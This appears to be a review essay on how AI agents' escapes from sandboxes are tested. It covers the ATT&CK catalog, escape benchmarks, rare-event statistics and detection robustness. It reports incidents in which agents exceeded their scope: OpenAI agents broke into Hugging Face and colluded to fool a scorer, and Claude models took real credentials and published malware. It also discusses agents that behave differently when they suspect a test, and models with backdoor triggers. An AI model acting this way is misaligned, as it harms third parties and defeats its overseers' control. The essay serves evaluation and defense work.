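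Other designers have moved toward whole operations. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses scenarios intended to capture the uncertainty of real attacks and how each step depends on earlier ones. CyberModelArena, by the security company Wiz, divides a full attack into five categories. According to *SecRespond* (2026), it also pairs different models with different agent software so that evaluators can see how much each contributes. This addresses a gap in ATT&CK, which has no entry for the software that lets a model link many steps together.

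### Technique, layer or stage

None of the public containment tests in this group uses ATT&CK to decide what to cover. SandboxEscapeBench uses the layers of a container system, and SandboxBench only cites the catalog. Rashidi describes two more such benchmarks, RedCode and SandboxEval, without mentioning ATT&CK as the basis for either. RedCode checks whether agents will write or run risky code, and SandboxEval checks for data leaks, unauthorized file changes and unwanted network access in the software that runs AI safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that AI companies use ATT&CK when they plan for attacks. They use it to describe what an attacker might do with a model, not to decide how to test a sandbox.

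One likely reason is that the catalog's techniques are broad. ATT&CK has a technique called Escape to Host, breaking out of a container or virtual machine to reach the computer underneath. An evaluator could run any one of the 18 tasks in SandboxEscapeBench and mark the technique as covered. The choice of task would matter because, in the first round, models that reliably solved the easiest tasks never solved the hardest.

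| Way to set coverage | Examples | What each entry stands for | What a test of every entry can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker technique | Anurin and colleagues; Kouremetis and colleagues | An action that attackers take | Other ways to perform the action, and which barrier failed |
| System layer | Marchand and colleagues | A part of the sandbox that can fail | Harm that requires no break in the sandbox |
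| Attack stage | Rodriguez and colleagues; AISI's attack scenarios | Progress toward an attacker's goal | Other routes through the same stage |

Layers are the most practical of the three for someone who has to repair a sandbox. If an agent gets out through the runtime, the operator knows which software to update or reconfigure. Marchand and colleagues could use their results to advise operators to configure containers tightly, install security updates promptly, and not rely on an ordinary container alone to hold a capable agent. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends a virtual machine around the container as a minimum.

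But layers describe only the container's barriers, and an agent may not need to break through one to get out. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* discusses three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which models reached the public internet from another company's test environment and accessed real organizations' systems. The instructions described the environment as an offline simulation, but it had a live internet connection. A test of the container's layers would not have detected this mismatch, because no layer had to fail for the models to reach the internet.

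Techniques are better at describing what an agent does with such a connection, whether or not anything broke. Stages add the order of events, so they can show that an agent is good at each step but poor at combining them, or the reverse. Neither specifies which barriers the sandbox should have. Most tests that use them place the targets inside the simulation, so an agent can get a perfect score without ever encountering the barriers that contain it.

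The review recommends a check that doesn't depend on any of the three lists. Before a test begins, the evaluators should write down the tools and passwords the agent has and every route it could take to the outside, then try those routes themselves. In the cases Anthropic disclosed, one attempt to load an outside web page would have shown that the simulation was not offline.

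## Escaping when told to and escaping unprompted

The models in Anthropic's incidents were told to break into a fictional company, but nobody told them to leave the simulation. Cases like these cast doubt on premise 4, that an agent's behavior when told to escape indicates what it will do unprompted.

### Between an order to escape and an order for slides

Many tests of hacking skill fall between elicited circumvention, which SandboxEscapeBench measures, and unprompted circumvention, as when the slide agent opens the payroll folder to find a missing figure. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes ExploitGym, in which an agent receives an input that triggers a software flaw and must develop it into a working attack. The agent is told to attack the flawed program but isn't told to go anywhere else.

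If an agent leaves its sandbox during a hacking test, the escape is unprompted because the task did not ask for it. But the evaluator has asked for an attack and has often switched off the safeguards that would normally block one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The escape rate in these tests is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for an agent asked to make slides.

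| What the evaluator asks for | Example | What a crossing shows | What the absence of a crossing can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An escape | SandboxEscapeBench | The agent can get out of this sandbox | The agent couldn't get out, refused, or had too little time or help |
| An attack on a target inside the sandbox | ExploitGym | The agent will carry an attack beyond its target | The agent respected the limit, found no opening, or solved the task without needing one |
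| Ordinary work | The slides | The agent will cross a limit that is in its way | The agent respected the limit, or nothing in the task made crossing it useful |

An unprompted escape requires a situation in which leaving would help, an attempt to leave, and an opening that lets the attempt succeed. Its probability is the product of three factors:

P(escape) = P(temptation) × P(attempt, given temptation) × P(success, given attempt)

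Suppose an agent is tempted to cross a limit in 1 percent of slide tasks, tries to in 3 percent of those, and succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts. With these invented numbers, it would escape about 30 times in a million tasks. A test in which the agent is told to escape estimates only the success rate, because the instruction replaces both the temptation and the agent's own decision to try. If temptations became ten times as common, the agent would escape 300 times instead of 30, but the test result would not change.

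A technique catalog also mainly concerns the last factor. An evaluator can learn from ATT&CK that intruders switch off security software, and build a sandbox where an agent could do the same. The catalog does not cover when an agent making slides would try to switch it off.

### Ability and inclination

Premise 4 is most plausible in a negative form: an agent that can't escape when it tries its hardest can't escape unprompted either. An agent's failure to escape in a test would therefore be reassuring if it had tried its hardest, but agents often don't, as GPT-5.2's refusals and early stops in AISI's test showed.

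Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and Mythos has fewer restrictions. Those safeguards would probably make Fable fail to escape in more tests, but they exist to stop people misusing the model and might not react at all to an agent that opens the wrong folder while making slides.

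An agent's success at escaping when told to is no better a guide to whether it will escape unprompted, because a model can become more able to escape and less inclined to do so. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model is better at finding vulnerabilities and less prone to escape in controlled tests. An evaluator who knew only about the improved skill would have predicted more escapes.

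An experiment at Anthropic separates the two more clearly. The company trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. It then gave the model simulated hacking tests in which another AI model made up the result of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems to complete its task. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The extra training presumably changed the model's inclinations much more than its skills.

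### Rates from a weakened sandbox

Evaluators can measure inclination more directly if they make escape easy. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. In terms of the formula, every scenario contains a temptation and an opening, so the result depends mostly on whether the agent makes the attempt. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

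Anthropic's figures for the launch of Mythos 5.2 are much lower. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

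The fall from 39 percent is too large to dismiss, but the gap between the two newer models means little because it would amount to two cases in 1,000 scenarios.

Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release, so both sets of figures may come from the same test. The figures could still differ, because an agent can reach outside its sandbox without using what it finds, for example by looking into a folder and leaving the contents alone. O'Rahilly and Kaviani make a similar distinction and find that recent models go on to misaligned behavior far less often than earlier ones. The lower figure is probably more informative for someone judging the model's conduct. The higher one is more useful to an operator who needs the sandbox to hold, because the agent has already crossed the limit by the time it decides whether to use anything.

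All these rates also depend on the scenarios, which Anthropic made tempting on purpose. They don't indicate how often a real task would contain a similar temptation. The rates can change even when the temptation stays the same. O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96 percent with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. These measures need not have changed the range of techniques open to the agent, so a coverage score could have stayed the same while the rate fell from, say, 25 percent to 1 percent.

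### What no crossings in 300 runs can show

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests of unprompted behavior and sees no crossings. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, the evaluator can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, when there are no crossings, this limit is three divided by the number of runs.

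Lower rates would be very hard to notice. At one crossing per 1,000 runs, the evaluator would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no crossings in 300 runs. An operator who then gave the agent a million similar tasks should expect roughly 1,000 crossings.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running ten scenarios 30 times each would give good evidence about those scenarios but much weaker evidence about others. If the agent's response depended entirely on the scenario, the 300 runs would amount to ten observations, and no crossings in ten observations is compatible with a true crossing rate of about 26 percent.

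### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym without the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that agents in these tests had found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold material about the test, and broke into it.

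The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure and used outside accounts whose credentials other people had left exposed online. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Several protections had failed by then. Many test environments shared one login for the package service, and agents used the service to leave messages for one another. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents began exploiting a different flaw the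 next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity from this second episode until July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

The circumstances that led agents out of the sandbox are more useful for designing tests than the flaws they used. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those agents discussed in messages to one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when they had more room to reason. An evaluation that used only short, solvable tasks could cover every technique in ATT&CK without creating these conditions.

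METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's first statement said the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) notes this disagreement and argues that a single event, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, supports no conclusion about frequency or intent.

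The incident also weakens the negative form of premise 4. METR found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An escape test with a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do. The agents' runs also weren't independent, so a statistical limit that assumes independent runs would not have applied to them.

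The agents also behaved differently than they would have in a product. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the software and standing instructions that surround the company's models in ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity and the internal prototype for most of the rest. This suggests that the models differ, although the shares also depend on how many agents ran on each.

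### The same behavior in office work

Agents have also done this when no one had asked them to hack. OpenAI's report includes an earlier case that closely resembles that of the slide agent. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning about it for a long time, the agent tried to break through the package service to get online. The attempt failed, but other agents in training had succeeded by May 26.

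Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent gained full control of its machine and changed the machine's clock. It received a positive reward, which makes such behavior more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack.

Neither task mentioned hacking, so both cases were fully unprompted. They suggest that a test of unprompted behavior should give the agent an ordinary task it can't finish with the tools it has. This design idea comes from studying what agents did when their work was blocked, and an evaluator would not find it in a list of attacker techniques.

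### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model gained access to a real organization's systems. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. Their instructions wrongly described the environment as offline and set no limits on where they could look.

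The connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic writes that monitoring during the tests could have revealed the problem sooner.

Each incident involved a different model, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, but it continued.
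- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. Early in the run its reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded, wrongly, that the internet it saw was simulated.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

The pattern is encouraging because the research model was the newest of the three, but Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

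It isn't obvious how an evaluator should count these runs. The models went beyond the limit Anthropic intended, but there was no technical limit to cross. Anthropic says none of them deliberately tried to escape, and it regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. An evaluator could use a catalog to label every action the models took against the three organizations, but would find no escape to label.

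The incidents also show how easily a modest sample could miss rare behavior. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had about a 99 percent chance of including none of the six, and ruling out a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 70,000 clean runs. Six is also a minimum, because Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

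Another test of Mythos 5 produced a far higher rate. AISI gave the model a hacking challenge and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. This rate and the rate of one in 23,500 both measure unsanctioned action by Claude models in hacking tests, but they come from different models, tasks and connections, and neither is an obvious choice for a general rate. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* similarly notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's disclosure establishes how often such incidents recur.

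Anthropic now wants the limits in these tests written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Angulo and colleagues would not accept an instruction as evidence that a test was sound, because that would mean relying on the tested model to comply. The two positions are compatible, since an instruction can reduce how often a model crosses the limits without proving that it never did.

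Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm that every task is solvable, and to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the real test. This is a good use of elicited circumvention, and it doesn't depend on premise 4, because the evaluator orders the escape to find holes in the sandbox and makes no prediction about what the model would do unasked.

### Software that behaves well under analysis

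Everything so far assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it would outside one. Malware analysts learned long ago not to assume this about the programs they study. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox to see what it does, so malware authors write programs that check for signs of a sandbox and stay harmless if they find any. A program that does nothing wrong under analysis may therefore be safe, or it may have detected the sandbox.

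Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, argue that tests of AI agents can fail in the same way. They think this failure becomes plausible when an agent works over many steps, can examine its surroundings with tools, and has a reason to appear safe because of training or the prospect of release. Agents can also use more kinds of evidence than malware, which mostly looks for technical traces of a virtual machine. An agent can read its instructions and files and infer whether its actions have real consequences. For example, the slide agent might notice that every employee in the company directory joined on the same day.

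Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its suspicion, that it is being tested. Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity, with a stronger effect in larger models. They also cite experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and the behavior survived standard safety training. Aonzo and colleagues present these as controlled demonstrations that such behavior is possible and don't claim that deployed agents do it.

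Their analogy to malware concerns the method of testing, and they also state that they are not calling agents malware. If a system can observe the conditions of a test, those conditions become part of its input, and its behavior may depend on them whether or not it has a stable goal. That dependence could come from training, the wording of the prompt or the surrounding software.

The analogy is imperfect because a malware author adds the check deliberately, so that the malware stays harmless when it detects a test, while an agent may suspect a test and behave no differently. An evaluator who finds that an agent suspected a test still has to determine whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

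Aonzo and colleagues make five recommendations:

- List what the agent can observe and what incentives it has, and work out how it might behave differently under observation.
- Run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result.
- Let the agent use realistic services, but hold back any action that can't be undone.
- Treat attempts to examine the test environment as a warning sign, and limit them.
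- Repeat the tests at unpredictable times after release.

Reporting the worst result seems especially valuable for containment. OpenAI's rate differed by a factor of more than 100 between two versions of the software around the model, so an average would not describe either version accurately. The advice about examining the environment is harder to apply, because agents make many of the same checks in ordinary work.

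### When most runs raise suspicion

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The 3.1 percent figure comes from a different test, so the two cannot simply be combined. But if the model were suspicious equally often in that test, only about 12 of 300 runs would be free of suspicion. Even if it crossed no limits in those 12, the true rate at which it crosses them when unsuspecting could be as high as 22 percent.

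The rate in real use could be higher or lower than 3.1 percent. It could be higher because a model that suspects a test may behave better. But the July incidents suggest that suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 published malicious software after concluding that it was in a simulation, and the agents at OpenAI cheated partly because they were trying to satisfy a scorer. A model might therefore cross more limits in a test than in real use, because it believes that the consequences are imaginary or that the score is what matters.

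Suspicion of being tested also makes the models harder to compare. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Some of the improvement since Mythos 5 could come from recognizing tests better. Opus 5.5 is some evidence against that explanation, since it presumably voiced suspicion less often and still had nearly the same rate as Mythos 5.2. An evaluator would have to vary how test-like the scenarios looked and see whether the rate changed to settle this.

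Records of real work avoid some of these difficulties because they contain the temptations agents actually meet. Google DeepMind used such records, from a million coding tasks, to find that most flagged events came from overeager or mistaken agents. But such a review can include only what the monitoring catches, and an agent doing real work may still believe it is in a test, as Mythos 5 did on the open internet.

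## Techniques that no catalog lists yet

Monitoring catches only behavior that somebody thought to look for, and tests built from a catalog have the same weakness. Premise 5 is that the catalog omits little or that its omissions can be bounded.

### New procedures, new techniques and new goals

A catalog can lack a procedure, a technique or a whole goal, and MITRE can repair some of these gaps more easily than others.

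A new procedure is a new way to carry out a technique that the catalog already lists. If the slide agent checked its internet connection in a way that none of MITRE's 26 examples describes, MITRE could add a 27th example to the same page. An evaluator who had already tested the internet check would get the same coverage score before and after the addition, even if the tests missed the new procedure.

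A new technique is a new general way to reach a goal that the catalog already lists. Attackers have always researched their targets, but only recently could they ask an AI chatbot to do it, and MITRE added an entry for this. This kind of gap does show up in the score, but only after the catalog is updated, and it looks small. An evaluator who had tested all 227 techniques would now have tested 227 of 228, or 99.6 percent.

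New goals are the hardest to fit into ATT&CK, because MITRE organizes the catalog by goal. It had no tactic for destroying data until 2019. MITRE covers financial fraud in a separate framework because, as Sundar explains, fraudsters combine some ATT&CK techniques with traditional methods of fraud. Agents may also have unfamiliar goals. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents stole credentials and broke into servers, as human intruders do, but METR concluded that their main goal was to fool an automatic scorer, which none of ATT&CK's 15 tactics describes.

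How easily a behavior fits into MITRE's ATT&CK catalog doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. ATT&CK has long listed the exploitation of software flaws, so an agent that discovers a flaw in its sandbox and escapes through it has used a new procedure for a listed technique. MITRE would need to add at most a new example, even though the sandbox has failed completely. Even if ATT&CK omits very few techniques, that doesn't show that the sandbox can be trusted.

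### Why entries lag behind use

For an incident to lead to a new catalog entry, a victim has to notice the attacker's method, someone has to publish an account of it, a contributor has to submit it to MITRE, and reviewers have to decide where it belongs. MITRE then has to release the entry, and new major versions come out twice a year. Evaluators can't write a test for the entry until it is released.

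A catalog built from incidents probably also underrepresents the stealthiest techniques, because victims are least likely to notice them. MITRE can avoid some of the delay by adding techniques that no known attacker has used, but somebody still has to think of them first.

AI models can improve a great deal between two releases of a technique catalog. Mythos Preview, which saturated SandboxEscapeBench, came less than five months after Opus 4.5, while ATT&CK's last three releases were about six months apart.

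### What AI systems have found

In several recent cases, AI models found attacks that experts had not listed. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models reached the target file by four routes that Marchand and colleagues had not planned. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages. That same month, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had improved the best known attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

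The three cases differ in how much was already known. All four routes in SandboxEscapeBench used weaknesses that were already public, so a more careful checklist might have caught them. The flaw in OpenAI's package service was not on any public list. HAWK lies in between. Researchers had already proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, but they did not know whether this was possible. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry, which cut the expected work of an attack on the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

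HAWK is a mathematical problem, not a sandbox, so it shows only that a long expert review can miss something a model finds in days. The cases also don't provide a rate of discovery, because companies have good reason to publish striking discoveries but seldom describe searches that found nothing. The cases show that something important is missing from the lists, but not how much.

### Detection that survives a new procedure

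Defenders can prepare for unlisted procedures by watching for traces that an attacker can hardly avoid leaving. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has worked on this since 2023 in a project called Summiting the Pyramid. The name refers to the Pyramid of Pain, security specialist David Bianco's ranking of the signs of an intrusion by how hard they are for an attacker to change.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense rates detections by robustness, meaning the effort an attacker needs to evade them. It places each trace an attacker leaves on a grid with five levels for how hard it is to avoid leaving the trace, and three columns for how hard it is to get around the source of the records. Traces that belong to the technique itself are at the top, and a rule that recognizes a malicious program by its file's fingerprint is at the bottom. The Center's *Overview* explains that the fingerprint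 changes if the attacker alters a single byte.

*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes how to build a robust detection rule. The defender first looks for a "spanning set", a set of traces that appears however someone carries out the technique. If there are several, the defender prefers those that are hardest to evade, then those most specific to malicious activity. Exclusions for false alarms come last and should depend only on details that are hard for an attacker to change, so that nobody can hide inside one. This precaution seems worthwhile because Sigma's maintainers added exclusions far more often than they withdrew them.

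The newest part of the project measures coverage below the level of the technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) introduces the "implementation", a distinct way of carrying out a technique, regardless of incidental details such as which hacking group used it. For example, attackers can schedule a program to run later on a Windows computer by typing a command, running a script or changing the system's settings directly, and each way leaves different traces. If a technique has eight implementations and a company's rules detect two, implementation coverage is 2/8, but an ordinary coverage chart would count the whole technique as covered. The Center has also written software that calculates this figure for a collection of Sigma rules, along with scores for robustness and for precision, which is how well a rule separates malicious activity from ordinary work.

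The eight implementations in a score of 2/8 are only the known ones, which the Center compiled from ATT&CK's examples and Atomic Red Team's tests. If a ninth exists, a company that scored 8/8 couldn't tell that its score should be 8/9. A rule based on a spanning set might still catch the ninth, which is the project's advantage over a longer list. But analysts can confirm that a trace is unavoidable only for known implementations, and a new technique or goal may not leave that trace.

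The project is also an imperfect fit for agent sandboxes. Its automatic scoring relies on two sources of Windows records, while much agent software runs in Linux containers. It also scores rules that detect actions rather than barriers that prevent them, so a very robust rule might reliably report an escape, but only after the agent is out.

### Open-ended searches and private tests

Evaluators can also look for unlisted methods directly through open-ended red teaming, in which they tell people or models to find any way through a defense instead of trying the entries on a list. For example, the research group Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, while the testing company Irregular was evaluating it on a hard set of hacking challenges.

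A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. In a separate project, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on the known attacks against simplified versions of AES, a widely used encryption method. The model at first refused to engage because it considered improvement impossible. After researchers urged it several times to look for something new, it found an attack on one simplified version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. In the work on HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and a second copy made it work. If the researchers had stopped a little earlier in either project, they would have recorded that an expert search found nothing.

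*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a determined search can find behavior too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss behavior that matters by looking in the wrong place. Red teaming can therefore prove that a way out of containment exists, but it can't establish that the remaining ways are few or unlikely.

Private test sets address a narrower problem by making a good score less likely to come from preparation, since developers can't train a model on tests they have never seen. AISI can also keep testing with its private tests now that a model has saturated the public ones. But people wrote the private tests too, so the tests still miss any technique those people didn't think of. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking which weaknesses the tests include.

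### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

Software testers can estimate how much they have missed without knowing what it is, using a method that *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes from ecology. Biologists who collect insects in a rain forest never catch every species, so they estimate how many remain from the number they have caught only once or twice. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. *STADS* treats each input as a specimen and each distinct behavior of the program, such as the path it takes through its code, as a species.

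Suppose a fuzzer tries 1,000 inputs and the program takes 12 different paths. Nine of the paths occur many times, and three occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimator, which dates from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, divides the number of behaviors seen exactly once by the number of inputs:

estimated chance that the next input shows a new behavior = 3 / 1,000 = 0.3 percent

This works because each input in the sample can be treated as if it were the next one, tried after the other 999. Three of the 1,000 inputs followed a path that none of the others did, so the next input should have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of following a new path. The tester can expect to try about 333 more inputs before the next discovery.

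If no input has exposed a security flaw so far, the same 0.3 percent is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will, since exposing a flaw would be a new behavior. This assumes that the testing tools detect any flaw that an input triggers.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a program that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives a chance of about seven in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million. Without such an estimate, the tester would have known only that the fuzzer had found no crashes and was still occasionally finding a new path.

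*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the framework as independent of any particular programming language, environment or testing goal. But its statistical assumptions require the chance of each behavior to stay roughly the same throughout the test, as it would if a biologist kept setting the same traps in the same forest.

Böhme's fuzzer did not fully follow this rule, because it tried variations on inputs that had revealed something new. Nearly six hours into the run, the number of paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000. Then the fuzzer suddenly found many more, reaching almost 5,000 by the twelfth hour. The estimation error shrank as new paths became rarer, and Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate overall.

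The estimator fails when the search is systematic. Suppose a program has 20 paths and a tester tries each one once. All 20 have occurred exactly once, so the estimator gives 20/20, a 100 percent chance of a new path, although none remain. Böhme therefore excludes tools that search systematically.

An adaptive opponent causes a more dangerous error, because the estimated chance of something new is then too low. If one random input in a million crashes a program, a fuzzer will seldom find it, and the estimate may be tiny. That estimate may be accurate for random inputs, but someone who has worked out which input causes the crash can send it every time. An agent trying to escape a sandbox resembles this opponent, since it can read the result of each attempt before it chooses the next.

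Random tests can also miss a whole region of behavior. Some programs show interesting behavior only when a file contains one exact value, and a fuzzer that never produces that value misses all the behavior that depends on it. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. Specimens from the other forests would give no evidence that those species exist. Böhme therefore considers it sensible to treat an estimate of the total number of behaviors only as a lower bound.

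### Forecasting behavior too rare to see in a test

Jones and colleagues start from a behavior that testers can name but have not seen, because it is too rare to appear in a small test. As the example of 300 clean runs showed, counting failures leaves a wide range of rates possible. They get more information from each request to a model by estimating the probability that the request produces the behavior, instead of recording whether it did so once. They estimate this probability by sending the same request many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers.

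A request that produces the behavior once in 10,000 tries will almost always look harmless in a single test. But if people send 10,000 such requests, the chance that at least one produces it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk at a larger scale from a trend in the riskiest requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces the behavior once in 10^6 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will fall by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The exponent would then be about 2.7 at 10,000 requests (once in about 460 tries) and about 1.8 at 100,000 (once in about 60). In practice, they fit this trend to the ten riskiest requests in their sample.

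Tests of the method mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes tested, the forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high because it gives a developer false confidence.

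In another experiment, more closely related to containment, the researchers had an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generate 100,000 sets of standing instructions. They then forecast how it would answer multiple-choice questions under them. Some of the questions were about self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its own weights (the numbers that define it) or other important information to an outside system. The forecasts of how likely the model was to choose a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the questions didn't test whether the model could get data out of a sandbox, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently in more open-ended situations.

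The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the samples, and they depended on the assumptions that requests in real use would resemble those in the test and that adversaries would not adapt. The most important limit for premise 5 is that somebody has to define a behavior before anyone can forecast it. The method may help with a listed technique that an agent uses very rarely, but it can't estimate how often an agent will use a technique that nobody has described.

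Neither Böhme nor Jones and colleagues tested whether an agent could escape a sandbox, and none of the other works named here applies their methods to that question. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, which did not attempt an exhaustive search, found no framework that treated a capable agent, its test environment and the response to an incident as a single problem. An evaluator who says the catalog omits little of importance may be right, but is relying on judgment rather than a measured bound.

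### The case for a fixed list

Marchand and colleagues left unknown flaws out of their benchmark because a fixed set of known ones gives them what they call "a controlled capability signal".

Testing agents on known flaws makes a failure easier to interpret, because each task comes with a working solution that shows success is possible. When an agent searches for an undiscovered flaw and fails, there may have been nothing to find. Experts can also judge in advance how hard a known flaw is to exploit. The three experts who rated the tasks agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

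Using old flaws also lets evaluators repeat the test. If the researchers had switched to newly discovered flaws between the rounds with Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, nobody could have told whether the newer model was better or the new flaws were easier to exploit.

Known flaws are also a realistic threat. The easiest tasks correspond to configuration mistakes that developers make in ordinary tools and hastily built agents. If an agent escapes through one of these mistakes, the operator has good reason to fix the sandbox, even if the list omits many other routes. Failure at every task is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the agent may still find a flaw like the one in OpenAI's package service.
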